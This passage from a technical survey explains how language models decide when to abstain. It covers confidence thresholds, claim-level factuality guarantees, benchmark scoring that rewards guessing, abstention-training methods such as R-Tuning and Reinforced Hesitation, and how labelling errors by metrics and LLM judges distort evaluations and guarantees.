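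If the estimates are exact, this rule never has a lower expected reward than always finishing, but it can still stop too early. Suppose *r* is 0.30 and the current chance of success is 0.25. The next few tokens will show whether the model has found a promising method, and the chance will become 0.50 or 0 with equal probability. Stopping now earns 0.30. Waiting for those tokens and then deciding earns 0.50 half the time and 0.30 the other half, an average of 0.40. Davidov and colleagues include a term for this benefit of waiting when they compare their rule with one that decides at a fixed position. The benefit disappears if unpromising attempts never recover.

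In practice, a small network estimates the chance of success from the model's internal activations. On OlympiadBench, a set of hard maths problems, the model Phi-3 was right 16% of the time when it answered everything. When it abstained on 90% of the problems, it was right on 64% of the rest, compared with 34% for other ways of choosing when to abstain. However, abstaining this often reduced the number of correct answers from 16 to about 6 per 100 problems.

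### Claims and their context

Goren and colleagues acknowledge that editing claims separately can leave a claim without the context it needs. They examined 619 claims in ten biographies and found 114 cases where one claim needed another to make sense. In 15 of these cases, the system at some threshold edited or removed the supporting claim but left the dependent one unchanged, and the result was unclear in only four of those 15. Such dependencies therefore seem to be a minor problem in biographies, though the sample comes from a single model. The maths results show that they matter much more in arguments.

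Statistical dependence between claims may be harder to avoid. Goren and colleagues also describe a way to choose θ so that the risk meets a target. It calibrates on 30% of the prompts, which for FActScore means about 55 prompts and perhaps 2,750 claims. The proof treats these claims and any future one as exchangeable, roughly meaning that it doesn't matter which answer each claim came from. But a model that is wrong about an obscure person's birthplace is probably more likely to be wrong about their career too, so 2,750 claims from 55 answers provide less evidence than 2,750 claims from separate answers. The measured risk was close to the target on average, but it varied from one calibration set to another. Conformal factuality avoids this problem by calculating one safe threshold per question.

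Deletion can also mislead when every remaining claim is true. When asked about John Estes, GPT-4 listed several people with that name and included a note that more information was needed to identify the right one. The filtered answer described only Sleepy John Estes, a blues guitarist, with no hint that there were others. The consequences could be worse with medical advice. If a system keeps "this drug is safe for most adults" but deletes a less certain warning about pregnancy, its factual risk may fall while the danger to some readers rises. Neither the guarantee nor the risk measure accounts for the information lost when a claim is deleted.

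### Vague texts and the value of information

A vague enough text is almost never wrong. When gpt-oss-20b wrote a biography of the film director George Cukor, Wikipedia did not support 70% of its claims. With θ = 98, Selective Abstraction reduced this to 17% but kept only 18% of the information. The revised text included the claim that Cukor "was an older adult" at the end of his life. Risk is the number of errors as a share of all claims, so adding truisms like this lowers it. If a text has two errors in ten claims, adding ten truisms cuts its risk from 20% to 10%.

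The risk figure means little without coverage, which is meant to expose such texts. The conformal factuality guarantee has no such safeguard. A system could meet the 80% target on biographies by deleting every claim in a random 73% of the answers and leaving the rest untouched. The actual method kept around half of the claims instead of 27%, but this advantage comes from the confidence scores, not the guarantee.

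Goren and colleagues had LLM judges compare 100 pairs of answers to find out whether readers would want the less specific texts. The judges preferred the abstracted version in 58 pairs and the original in 21, with 21 ties. For GPT-5.2's answers, however, they preferred the original in 12 of 20 pairs and the abstracted version in three. The two versions were often about equally correct, and the original had more detail. Twenty pairs is a small sample, but the result suggests that abstraction is less useful for models that make fewer mistakes, even where it greatly improves AURC in relative terms.

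The measure of information is also approximate. For 500 claims, the researchers compared the values based on Wikidata with values from an AI agent that could search the web. The correlation was 0.75 and the average difference was 0.135, which is larger than the gap between "born in London" and "born in England". Such errors may partly average out over a long text. A more basic problem is that rarity is not the same as importance. In the Earhart example, her exact birthday carries 0.69 units of information and the fact that she was an aviator carries only 0.39, though most readers would rather lose the birthday.

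Outside factual text, counting entities makes little sense. Goren and colleagues tried their method on forecasts, moral questions and personal advice, but reported only examples because they had no suitable measures of risk and coverage. One prompt was about why a friend had not replied to messages after an argument. At θ = 90, the method produced the suggestion that the friend "might be experiencing something or be in a particular state". Without a measure of information, a confidence threshold can still produce such text, but nobody can draw the risk–coverage curve that would show how much the reader has lost.

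## The view that abstaining is a reply the model should learn

The methods described so far mostly let the model answer first and then apply a threshold to decide what the user sees. In the fourth view, the model itself writes "I don't know" when an answer would probably be wrong, without a separate selection function. Its training or instructions determine how often it abstains.

Teaching the model to abstain makes the system simpler to run, since it needs no second model or batch of extra samples. It also removes the need to add up the probabilities of different wordings, because one only has to check whether the reply was an answer and, if so, whether it was right. And training can improve the answers themselves, which a selection function cannot do.

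### Why models guess

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that models guess largely because of how researchers grade them. Most tests give 1 point for a right answer and 0 for anything else, including "I don't know". A model that knows the answers to 70 of 100 questions and declines the rest scores 70. A second model with the same knowledge guesses on the other 30 and gets three right, so it scores 73 despite giving 27 false answers.

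They prove that under such a grade, abstaining is never the best reply, whatever probabilities the model assigns to the replies being right. Some reply other than an abstention must be right, and there are finitely many plausible replies, so at least one has a nonzero chance of being right. Its expected score is above zero, while an abstention always scores zero. In Chow's terms, this grade sets *c* = 1, which penalizes abstaining as much as an error, so the rule never abstains.

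Some errors arise in the first stage of training, before any grading. This stage fits the model to a large body of text, and facts such as birthdays follow no pattern that would let the model infer the ones it has not learned. Kalai and colleagues show that if 20% of the birthdays in the text appear only once, a calibrated model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. Later training could teach the model to decline these questions, but developers who want high test scores have little reason to train for this.

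In mid-2025, Kalai and colleagues examined ten influential benchmarks, including GPQA (graduate-level science), SWE-bench (software repairs) and Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions in many fields). Nine gave no credit for "I don't know". One of the nine, Humanity's Last Exam, also reports calibration error, but its main score is accuracy. The exception was WildBench, in which a language model rates replies to real users' requests from 1 to 10. Its instructions assign 3 or 4 to a reply that does not help the user and 5 or 6 to a fair one with factual errors, so even there a partly false answer may score higher than an honest refusal.

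### A threshold stated in the question

Their remedy is to add an instruction to each question in existing tests: answer only if you are more than *t* confident. The instruction also states the scoring, which is 1 point for a right answer, 0 for "I don't know" and a penalty of *t*/(1 − *t*) for a wrong answer. If the model's answer has a probability *p* of being right, its expected score is

*p* − (1 − *p*) · *t*/(1 − *t*).

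Multiplying by 1 − *t* gives *p*(1 − *t*) − (1 − *p*)*t*, which simplifies to *p* − *t*. Answering therefore beats abstaining exactly when *p* > *t*.

This is Chow's rule with *c* = 1 − *t*. To see why, count how far each outcome falls short of the best score, then rescale so that an error costs 1:

| Outcome | Points | Shortfall | Shortfall × (1 − *t*) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| "I don't know" | 0 | 1 | 1 − *t* |
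| Wrong | −*t*/(1 − *t*) | 1/(1 − *t*) | 1 |

With *t* = 0.75, a wrong answer loses 3 points and *c* is 0.25. At 80% confidence, a model's expected score from answering is 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2 points, so it should answer. At 70%, the expected score is −0.2, so it should decline. (The paper prints a penalty of 2 for this threshold, but its formula gives 3; a penalty of 2 corresponds to a threshold of two thirds.) Setting *t* = 0 restores the usual grade, and *t* = 0.9 makes the penalty 9.

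Several school and university entrance exams have already penalized wrong answers. The main change is to state the penalty in the question. Kalai and colleagues concede that the ideal penalty would reflect real harm, which differs between users and applications. But if the test doesn't state the penalty, a model that abstains often and one that rarely abstains each do better under different penalties, and neither is best overall. If the test states it, one model could be best at every penalty, even if the penalties are arbitrary.

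They call this ability behavioural calibration. At every threshold *t*, the model answers when its chance of being right is above *t* and declines otherwise. An auditor can check this by comparing accuracy and error rates at different thresholds, without asking the model for a probability. Whether current models respond to such instructions has to be tested separately.

The proposal again specifies how abstaining is scored relative to answering, but someone must still judge whether an answer is right. For a biography, Kalai and colleagues suggest counting any reply with at least one falsehood as an error, though they note that degrees of error would be more natural. The simpler rule brings back the problem that a model would often have to withhold a long answer even if nearly all its claims were true. Kalai and colleagues also acknowledge that sorting replies into right, wrong and "I don't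 know" leaves out other ways to express doubt, such as hedging or omitting a detail.

### Early methods of teaching abstention

Changing the tests gives developers a reason to train models to abstain, but not a method for doing it. Zhang, Diao and colleagues (2023) introduced one of the earlier methods, R-Tuning. They have the model answer every question in a training set, then add "I am sure" to the reference answer where the model was right and "I am unsure" where it was wrong. Fine-tuning on these examples teaches the model to attach the right phrase to its answers to new questions.

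R-Tuning gave LLaMA-13B an average precision of 68.9 on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of many subjects, compared with 51.9 for ordinary fine-tuning. Average precision measures how well confidence ranks right answers above wrong ones. On ParaRel, a set of factual questions, the score rose only from 94.0 to 94.4, and for LLaMA-7B on unfamiliar ParaRel topics it fell from 78.1 to 74.6. The labels also describe what one version of the model knew, so they go out of date when the model changes.

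Cohen, Dobler and colleagues (2024), in *I Don't Know*, did without question-and-answer data. They added a token meaning "I don't know" to the vocabulary and continued training on ordinary text. When the model's favourite next token is wrong, training moves part of the target from the correct token to the new one. The share moved is

½ × (1 − *P*(correct token) / *P*(favourite token)).

If the text continues with "Canberra", and the model gives that word a probability of 0.2 but gives its top prediction, "Sydney", 0.5, the share is 0.3. Training then targets a probability of 0.7 for "Canberra" and 0.3 for the new token. The factor of one half ensures that the new token's target never exceeds the correct token's. When the top prediction is correct, an extra penalty pushes the new token's probability toward zero. Using a single token for refusals also avoids splitting their probability among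 many wordings.

They tested this with Mistral-7B, a 2023 model, on TriviaQA and on PopQA, which has questions about entities of varying popularity:

| Method | TriviaQA: right among answered | TriviaQA: right among all | PopQA: right among answered | PopQA: right among all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 52.0% | 52.0% | 35.5% | 35.5% |
| Threshold on first-token probability | 70.4% | 41.1% | 64.6% | 20.6% |
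| Agreement among samples | 68.5% | 52.5% | 68.7% | 20.4% |
| "I don't know" token | 72.5% | 52.0% | 78.1% | 20.5% |

On TriviaQA, the new token removed many errors without reducing the number of right answers. On PopQA, the model gave 15 fewer right answers per 100 questions. In the two smallest models tested, with 70 and 160 million parameters, the number of right answers collapsed.

### Rewarding abstention directly

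More recent methods use reinforcement learning. The model writes several responses to each problem, a program scores them, and training makes the higher-scoring ones more likely. The usual reward is 1 for a right answer and 0 otherwise, which gives abstaining no advantage over a wrong guess. *Honesty over Accuracy* (Mohamadi, Wang and Li, 2025) proposes Reinforced Hesitation, which gives +1 for a right answer, 0 for "I don't know" and −λ for a wrong answer. Answering then has a higher expected reward than abstaining when the chance of being right is above λ/(1 + λ). This is the scoring rule of Kalai and colleagues with λ = *t*/(1 − *t*), applied during training.

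They trained separate copies of Qwen3.5-4B, a small reasoning model, with different penalties. These are the results on 2,538 of the harder problems from MATH, with 16 attempts at each:

| Penalty λ | Implied threshold | Right | Abstained | Wrong | Right among answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 88.5% | 0.1% | 11.4% | 88.6% |
| 1 | 0.50 | 87.6% | 6.1% | 6.3% | 93.3% |
| 2 | 0.67 | 85.8% | 8.2% | 6.1% | 93.4% |
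| 5 | 0.83 | 81.8% | 13.0% | 5.2% | 94.0% |
| 10 | 0.91 | 62.9% | 34.4% | 2.8% | 95.8% |

A penalty of 1 nearly halved the errors while reducing right answers by less than one per 100 problems. Raising the penalty from 5 to 10 was a much worse trade, losing almost eight right answers for each error avoided. It is still worthwhile if an error does ten times as much harm as a right answer does good.

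The method can also fail at high penalties. On logic puzzles in which some characters always lie and others always tell the truth, a smaller model, Qwen3-1.7B, was wrong about 15% of the time without a penalty. With λ = 1, it solved 77.5% of the puzzles, abstained on 19.5% and got 3% wrong. With λ = 20, it learned to abstain on everything, which scores zero. The copy trained with λ = 10 would have done better under the same penalty of 20, averaging 0.56 points per puzzle.

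Mohamadi and colleagues also ran the separately trained MATH models in sequence. The most cautious model tries each problem first, and if it abstains, the next model tries. This sequence got 90.0% of the problems right with an average of 1.58 attempts per problem, compared with 91.1% for a majority vote over 16 attempts by the model trained without a penalty.

In theory, applying a threshold of λ/(1 + λ) to a calibrated confidence score would give the same result as training the model to decide whether to answer. Mohamadi and colleagues reply that estimating confidence accurately is harder than making that decision. In long problems, the model may also have to decide whether to keep searching before it has a candidate answer to score. The researchers compared their models with one trained to state a calibrated confidence, to which they applied the theoretical threshold. The two approaches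 performed about equally without a penalty. At λ = 10, Reinforced Hesitation got 62.9% right and 2.8% wrong, while the confidence threshold got 42.7% right and 2.6% wrong.

The threshold may explain some of this gap. Moving it from 0.67 to 0.83 hardly changed the results, but moving it to 0.91 cut the share of right answers from 80.9% to 42.7%, which suggests that the stated confidences were clustered at a few values. Even with a penalty of 10, the model would have scored better with the threshold left at 0.83, and the gap would have been about a third smaller. An operator with some labelled problems could have found this without retraining the model.

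Other work builds the risk–coverage trade-off into training. In *SelectLLM*, Mao, Durand and colleagues (2026) fine-tune a model to perform well on the questions it accepts. They report high accuracy and better abstention than standard baselines on TriviaQA, CommonsenseQA and a set of questions about medical concepts. In *Aligning Language Models with Selective Prediction*, Luo, Wu and colleagues (2026) also integrate selective prediction into language models, and a person decides the questions the model declines.

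### One point instead of a curve

A full risk–coverage curve requires an answer and a score for every question, but a model trained to abstain usually gives either an answer or a refusal, with no score. Testing it therefore gives one coverage and one selective risk, which is a single point, so the area under the curve is undefined.

This makes many published comparisons hard to interpret. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Strong Yet Controllable LLM Abstention Without Learning to Abstain*, imagine one model that answers 5% of questions and gets 99% of those right, and another that answers 80% and gets 90% of those right. The first answers 0.05% of all questions wrongly and about 5% correctly, while the second answers 8% wrongly and 72% correctly. These figures don't show which model is better at choosing which questions to answer, since the second might also reach 99% if it answered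 only the 5% it was most confident about.

Any single score also implies a penalty for abstaining. A refusal counts as an error in accuracy over all questions (*c* = 1) and as a success in the share of false answers (*c* = 0). Another common score, accuracy minus the share of false answers, puts a refusal halfway between the two (*c* = 0.5). A method can therefore move up or down a ranking just because it abstains more often.

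Zhang, Wang and colleagues instead compare methods at matched coverage. They set an external threshold on another system so that it answers the same share of questions as the trained model, then compare the error rates. They divide the difference into two parts: how much training improved the answers, and how well each method chose which questions to decline.

Suppose a model originally gets 40 of 100 questions wrong. After abstention training, it declines 30 questions, 24 of which it originally got wrong, and makes four fewer errors on the rest than before. That leaves 40 − 24 − 4 = 12 errors in 70 answers, or 17%. An external threshold that declined the same 30 questions would leave 16 errors, or 23%, because it cannot change the answers. The whole difference comes from better answers, although it could make the trained model look better at abstaining.

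The actual results were close to this. The main abstention method in the study was TruthRL, which uses rewards of +1, 0 and −1 and so resembles Reinforced Hesitation with λ = 1. The researchers tested it with three models of 7 or 8 billion parameters on Natural Questions, PopQA and TriviaQA. On average, 84.3% of the questions TruthRL declined were ones the original model got wrong. The figure was 84.6% for a threshold on semantic entropy, but only 59.5% for a threshold on average token log-probability. TruthRL's remaining advantage came from better answers.

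This suggests training a model only to answer accurately and then adding an external threshold. Zhang, Wang and colleagues did this with a probe, a simple classifier that predicts from the model's internal activations whether an answer is correct. The table shows average error rates among answered questions, with coverage matched within each row. UCPO is another reinforcement-learning method for abstention.

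| Abstention method | Its error rate | Original model with probe | Accuracy-trained model with probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| R-Tuning | 29.0% | 24.8% | 20.9% |
| TruthRL, abstention reward 0 | 26.9% | 31.5% | 26.0% |
| UCPO | 32.0% | 26.1% | 22.6% |

The external threshold clearly beat R-Tuning and UCPO, even without accuracy training. The result against TruthRL was much closer. Across three versions of TruthRL with different abstention rewards, the accuracy-trained model with a probe won 17 of 27 comparisons, by an average of 1.5 percentage points. The whole advantage came from Qwen3-8B, the only reasoning model, and TruthRL was slightly ahead on the other two models. The probe also needs answers labelled right or wrong, and the researchers had to refit it after accuracy training, which often weakened the model's own confidence signals.

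Coverage also affects the comparison in the MATH experiment. At λ = 5, Reinforced Hesitation and the confidence threshold both answered about 87% of the problems, and 6.0% and 6.7% of their answers, respectively, were wrong. The gap is much larger at λ = 10, but there one model answered 66% of the problems and the other answered 45%. Direct training may still have an advantage on long reasoning problems, but this experiment gives only weak evidence that it makes a model better at choosing which problems to decline.

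### Moving the threshold after training

Those who prefer an external threshold also argue that an operator can move it at any time. A hospital and a quiz app could then use the same model at different error rates. With a trained policy, each would need its own model, and even retraining may not produce the desired coverage.

In TruthRL, abstention rewards of −0.5, 0 and 0.5 imply confidence thresholds of 0.25, 0.50 and 0.75. Qwen2.5-7B models trained with these rewards answered 51.7%, 50.6% and 47.0% of the questions in Natural Questions, so tripling the threshold lowered coverage by only 4.7 percentage points. At the highest threshold, 37.7% of the answers were wrong, whereas a model following Chow's rule with accurate probabilities would have kept this below 25%. Coverage differed by at most 5 percentage points across the three rewards in eight of the nine combinations of model and dataset.

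Penalties changed coverage more in the MATH experiment, but each penalty required a separate model. When Mohamadi and colleagues trained one model with the penalty stated in the prompt, its abstention rate varied by only 8 percentage points, compared with 34 across the separate models.

An external threshold added to a model that already abstains can withhold more answers, but it cannot recover an answer to a question the model declined. TruthRL answered only 20% of PopQA questions with Qwen3-8B, so an operator who wanted 40% coverage could not get it by adjusting the threshold.

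This limit comes from discarding the score, but a model can learn to abstain and still keep the score. R-Tuning gives a probability for "I am sure" along with every answer. *Refusal Tokens* (Jain, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2024) trains a model to begin each reply with one of two special tokens, one for refusals and one for responses. The operator sets a threshold, and the model refuses only when the refusal token's probability is above it. When asked when George Orwell wrote "The Invisible Man", the model points out at a low threshold that H. G. Wells wrote it, but at a high threshold it replies that Orwell wrote it in 1952.

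The training data covered several reasons to refuse, including unsafe requests and questions with missing information, so the token's probability measures how much a request resembles these cases, not the chance that an answer would be wrong. An operator with a target error rate would still have to calibrate the threshold on labelled answers, as with any other confidence score.

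## How correctness is decided for free-form answers, and what labelling errors do

All four views depend on labels of right and wrong. Operators use them to set thresholds and certify error rates, developers use them to reward models, and researchers use them to compare confidence scores, even those that can be computed without labels, such as semantic entropy. In digit recognition, the label comes from comparing two symbols, but free text requires a correctness function, a procedure that takes a question, a generated answer and usually a reference answer, and returns "right" or "wrong". Every such procedure makes mistakes, which are called strict errors when it fails a right answer and lenient errors when it passes a wrong one.

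### Comparing words

Exact match marks an answer correct only if it is identical to a reference, usually after minor clean-up such as ignoring capitalisation. Almost all of its errors are correct answers marked wrong.

Word-overlap measures give partial credit. Token F1 counts the words that the answer and the reference share, in any order. ROUGE-L counts the words in the longest sequence that occurs in both texts in the same order, with gaps allowed. Dividing either count by the length of the answer gives precision, and dividing it by the length of the reference gives recall. The F1 score is 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

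AUROC needs yes-or-no labels, so researchers have to choose a cut-off score at or above which an answer counts as correct. *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models* (Santilli, Goliński and colleagues, 2025) lists ROUGE-L cut-offs from earlier work that range from 0.1 to 1.0. Suppose the reference is "Canberra". The reply "It is Canberra" has a ROUGE-L F1 of 0.50, and "The capital of Australia is Canberra" has 0.29, so a cut-off of 0.3 would mark the full sentence wrong. A cut-off of 0.1 would accept it, but would also accept wrong answers to other questions. If the reference is "July 24, 1897", the wrong reply "She was born on July 2, 1898" scores 0.20. The reply "July 24, 1898" is also wrong but scores 0.67, higher than both correct sentences about Canberra.

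Using recall alone removes the penalty for long replies, but then "Canberra, Sydney or Melbourne" gets full marks. Software can also add errors. ROUGE-2 compares pairs of adjacent words, and BLEU compares sequences of up to four. Ielanskyi and colleagues found that widely used implementations of ROUGE-2 return zero when either text has fewer than two words, and those of BLEU do so when either has fewer than four. The reply "Canberra" therefore scores zero even when the reference is also "Canberra". This affects many questions, because most reference answers in the common question-answering datasets have one or two words.

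### Comparing meanings

Embedding methods use a neural network to convert each text into a list of numbers, then measure how similar the lists are. They can recognize paraphrases, but they also need a cut-off, and Santilli and colleagues found that agreement with human labels depended heavily on it. Answers with different meanings can also have similar embeddings. For example, "Canberra" and "Sydney" appear in similar contexts, so their embeddings may be close even though only one is correct.

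Entailment is more precise because it has a direction, but this means that someone has to choose the direction. In SGen, Lee and colleagues require the answer to entail the reference, yet they accepted "released in 2008" as the release date of the film *Benjamin Button*, where the reference was December 25, 2008. The entailment there runs the other way, from the full date to the year. (The reply also gets the film's title wrong, which the label ignores.)

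SGen's automatic score passes the reply for a different reason. An entailment classifier reads the reply and the reference, and divides its probability among three relations. The reply may entail the reference, contradict it, or be neutral, which means that it implies neither that the reference is true nor that it is false. Suppose the classifier gives these relations 0.04, 0.03 and 0.93, respectively. A score based on entailment would be 0.04, but SGen uses 1 minus the probability of contradiction, which is 0.97. Anything short of a contradiction can pass, even a reply that does not address the question. The table applies five correctness functions to four invented replies, assuming that the entailment classifier makes no mistakes:

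| Reply | Exact match | ROUGE-L F1 of at least 0.5 | Reply entails reference | Reference entails reply | No contradiction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "In 2008" | wrong | wrong (0.40) | wrong | right | right |
| "On Christmas Day 2008" | wrong | wrong (0.29) | right | right | right |
| "December 24, 2008" | wrong | right (0.67) | wrong | wrong | wrong |
| "It stars Brad Pitt" | wrong | wrong (0) | wrong | wrong | right |

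ROUGE-L marks only the reply with the wrong date as correct. The two entailment tests differ only on "In 2008", and the better label there depends on how precise an answer the user needs. SGen limits the damage from irrelevant replies by using hand labels to set the cut-off on its automatic score. But if the labellers accept "released in 2008", the guarantee covers answers that are less precise than the definition suggests.

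### LLM judges, unit tests and people

An LLM judge takes the question, the reference answer and the generated answer as input, and outputs "yes" or "no". Farquhar and colleagues evaluated semantic entropy using a common prompt that instructs the judge to check whether the proposed answer means the same as the expected one. A capable judge should grade "On Christmas Day 2008" correctly.

Judges that grade against a reference answer tend to be too strict. *Beyond Case Law* (2026) compares an LLM judge with human raters on GPT-4o's answers to legal questions, and they agreed on 88.3% of the answers. On 10.8%, the judge rejected an answer that the raters considered right, and on 0.9% it accepted one they considered wrong. Some of the answers it wrongly rejected were accurate but less specific than the reference. *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection* (2026) finds a similar imbalance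 in 624 answers, with 66 wrongly rejected and 5 wrongly accepted, and attributes most of the wrong rejections to incomplete references. For 26 correct answers that had been labelled wrong based on the references, judges gave average scores of 0.29 to 0.34 with only the references and 0.65 to 0.78 with retrieved facts.

A judge may also ignore the reference. *Judging Against the Reference* (2026) tests this by replacing the correct reference with a wrong one and asking judges to grade answers against it. The judges became much less reliable because they relied on what they had learned in training when it conflicted with the reference. Several common prompt changes did not solve the problem. Ignoring the reference can help a judge grade correctly when the reference is wrong, but it can cause labelling errors when the judge is mistaken.

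Unit tests check what a program does, so they need no reference answer. Ielanskyi and colleagues recommend using more tasks with exact checks of this kind, including writing texts that must satisfy stated constraints. Judges did poorly on those texts unless the researchers adapted the prompt, because a valid text may mean something completely different from the reference. Unit tests can also mislabel programs, since a program with a bug can pass every test, but the same program always gets the same label.

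Human labels are the usual standard for checking the other functions, though they can also inherit errors from the reference. Santilli and colleagues collected four labels for each of 450 answers. They told the annotators to compare each answer with the reference and not to use their own knowledge, so a true answer missing from the reference should still count as wrong. The prompted judge (Qwen2.5-72B) and AlignScore (a smaller model trained to compare the content of two texts) agreed best with these labels, followed by ROUGE-L recall with a cut-off that required every word of the reference.

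### Random labelling errors

Some labelling errors are essentially random, such as when a judge gives a different verdict on a second run. Suppose each label has a probability *p* of being flipped, regardless of the answer or its confidence score. Ielanskyi and colleagues show that the measured AUROC is then

AUROC × (1 − 2*p*) + *p*.

With a true AUROC of 0.85 and *p* = 0.1, the result is 0.85 × 0.8 + 0.1 = 0.78. To see why, pick one answer labelled right and one labelled wrong:

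- Both labels are correct with probability 0.9² = 0.81. The first answer then has the higher score 85% of the time.
- Both labels are wrong with probability 0.1² = 0.01. The two answers have swapped places, so the first has the higher score only 15% of the time.
- Exactly one label is wrong with probability 0.18. The two answers are then both right or both wrong, so each is equally likely to have the higher score.

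Adding these up gives 0.81 × 0.85 + 0.01 × 0.15 + 0.18 × 0.5 = 0.78.

The formula is exact only when right and wrong answers are equally common. Santilli and colleagues derive a version for any mix, which simplifies to

measured AUROC = 0.5 + (AUROC − 0.5) × (*a* + *b* − 1),

where *a* is the share of answers labelled right that are right, and *b* is the share of answers labelled wrong that are wrong. With an equal mix, *a* and *b* are both 1 − *p*, which gives the first formula. But suppose the model is right 90% of the time. Out of 1,000 answers, flipping 10% of the labels turns 90 right answers into apparent errors and leaves 90 of the 100 real errors labelled wrong. Half of the apparent errors are therefore right answers, so *b* is 0.5, while *a* is 0.99. The measured AUROC falls from 0.85 to 0.67. The same rate of random error thus does more damage as models become more accurate.

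Random errors do not change the expected order of confidence scores by AUROC, as long as *a* + *b* is greater than 1. In the 90% example, scores with true AUROCs of 0.85 and 0.80 would have measured values of about 0.67 and 0.65. Because the gap is smaller, it takes more questions to detect.

### Errors that favour one confidence score

The order can change when the labelling errors depend on something that also affects the confidence score. Santilli and colleagues call this mutual bias, and their main example is answer length. ROUGE-L F1 and sequence probability both penalize long answers, so a long correct answer is likely to get a low confidence score and also be labelled "wrong". This makes the confidence score look better than it is.

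In an invented set of 100 answers, 80 are right and 20 are wrong, and half of each group is short and half long. Length is unrelated to correctness here, so a score that ranks short answers higher has a true AUROC of 0.50. If a word-overlap measure wrongly marks 20 of the 40 long correct answers as wrong, two thirds of the answers labelled right are short, compared with a quarter of those labelled wrong, and the measured AUROC of the length score rises to 0.71. A useful score that does not depend on length, with a true AUROC of 0.75, falls to 0.63, below the length score, because half of the answers labelled wrong are actually right.

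Santilli and colleagues found this pattern when they tested 7 correctness functions with 8 methods of estimating uncertainty, on 4 question-answering datasets and 4 models of around 7 billion parameters each. Two baselines that used only the number of tokens or characters in the answer were competitive under the lexical and embedding-based functions, but ranked last under the judges. The rankings of sequence probability, its length-normalized version and trained probes also changed a lot depending on the correctness function. The models had to answer in a brief but complete sentence, which probably made the problem worse, since many of the references were much shorter.

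*The Illusion of Progress* (2025) reports similar changes for methods of detecting false answers. The measured performance of one method, eRank, fell by 30.6% and 36.4% in two tests when an LLM judge replaced ROUGE. For the Mistral model, AUROCs based on ROUGE and on the judge had a correlation of only 0.55. Semantic entropy was relatively stable.

Judges are less sensitive to length, but they can share other biases with a confidence score. Santilli and colleagues suggest that writing style might affect both a judge's verdicts and a model's stated confidence. They also warn against using the same model as both the judge and part of the scoring method.

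*When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection* shows that overall accuracy is not enough to rule out such problems. On a pooled set of answers, every LLM judge's grades led to the same choice of confidence rule as the human labels, but this did not always hold within individual groups of answers. The paper compares six pairs of rules in each of eight groups, making 48 comparisons. When DeepSeek graded on a five-point scale, its systematic errors shifted 29 of these comparisons away from the rule the human labels favoured. The number fell to 4 when DeepSeek only named the type of error and a fixed table converted that to a score. In one group, the five-point grades led to the wrong choice of rule. Shuffling the grading errors among answers with the same human label kept their number and size unchanged, but only 8.2% of the shuffles still led to the wrong choice, so it came mainly from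 which answers were misgraded.

A correctness function can also affect a selection function trained on its labels. Stacey, Orgad and colleagues (2026), in *A Robust Evaluation of Probe Robustness*, trained probes to predict correctness from a model's internal activations. They scored how well each probe ranked answers, with 1 for a perfect ranking and 0 for one no better than chance. For long answers by Llama-3.1-8B, a probe trained and tested on AlignScore labels scored 0.39. A probe trained on an LLM judge's labels scored −0.08 when tested on AlignScore labels, even though the training and test questions came from the same source. Probes trained on the judge's labels did better when they were also tested on the judge's labels. For long answers, the two correctness functions seem to measure substantially different things, so a probe may score well only when it is tested with the same function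 that labelled its training data.

### Choosing and averaging correctness functions

The choice of correctness function gives researchers considerable freedom, even if they use it unintentionally. Ielanskyi and colleagues measured how much a method could gain from the most favourable choice. Their reference was the average over several LLM judges, and the table shows how often some of the methods were among the best three:

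| Method | Among the best three, average of judges | Among the best three, most favourable function |
|---|---|---|
| Least probable token in the answer | 12.5% | 50.0% |
| Length-normalized sequence probability | 12.5% | 44.4% |
| Length of the answer | 31.2% | 56.2% |
| Sequence probability of the greedy answer | 37.5% | 68.8% |
| Semantic entropy, length-normalized | 56.2% | 66.7% |

With a correctness function that favours it, answer length matches the best method's reference result. A paper that reports results under only one correctness function therefore gives weak evidence that its method is better than the alternatives.

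Their remedy is to compute the AUROC separately with each judge and average the results. They varied the judge's model, prompt and random sampling. With one judge, the standard deviation of the measured AUROC reached 0.04, so two methods could easily differ by 0.05 by chance. Using four judges roughly halved the standard deviation, and using more than about ten brought little further benefit. Judging the answers for the whole set of experiments cost about $40.

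Averaging removes the errors that differ between judges but not the ones they share. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, measured how much judges' errors overlap when they choose the better of two responses. Their main group had ten judges, made from five small open-weight models with two prompts each. The correlation between two judges' errors averaged 0.206. For *n* judges with an average correlation of ρ, the equivalent number of independent judges is

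*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)ρ),

which is about 3.5 here. Ignoring the overlap can also make a comparison look too certain. In one category of questions, the researchers repeatedly drew panels of 100 response pairs, which gave 1,000 votes from the ten judges. In 28% of the panels, a test that treated every vote as independent found a significant difference, while a test with one observation per pair did not.

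Better judges make fewer errors, but they may share a larger proportion of them. GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were each right on 91% to 93% of one set of pairs. Their errors had a correlation of 0.56, which makes the three judges equivalent to about 1.4 independent ones. A majority vote of the three was right 93.3% of the time, barely better than a single judge. If their errors had been independent, it would have been right about 98% of the time. Using different companies' models did not help much, since the errors of frontier judges from different providers were about as correlated as those of three Gemini models.

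Six frontier judges were equivalent to only 1.9 independent judges. Adding weaker open-weight judges raised this to 3.8, but the larger group's majority vote was slightly less accurate than that of the best three judges. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) finds that even a different kind of automatic grader tends to make the same errors as LLM judges. The two kinds agreed with each other more than with the human labels. Some of the disagreement with the human labels may come from the labels themselves or the grading instructions rather than the graders.

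### What labelling errors do to a guarantee

Labelling errors can change which method looks best in a comparison, and they can make a certified method's guaranteed error rate false. By SGen's identity, the true error rate among accepted answers is the measured rate, plus the share of those answers that are wrong but labelled correct, minus the share that are correct but labelled wrong.

In the legal example, the judge failed 37.9% of GPT-4o's answers, but the true error rate by human labels was 37.9 + 0.9 − 10.8 = 28.0%. An operator who trusted the judge would withhold answers unnecessarily, though a certificate based on the judge's labels would be safe.

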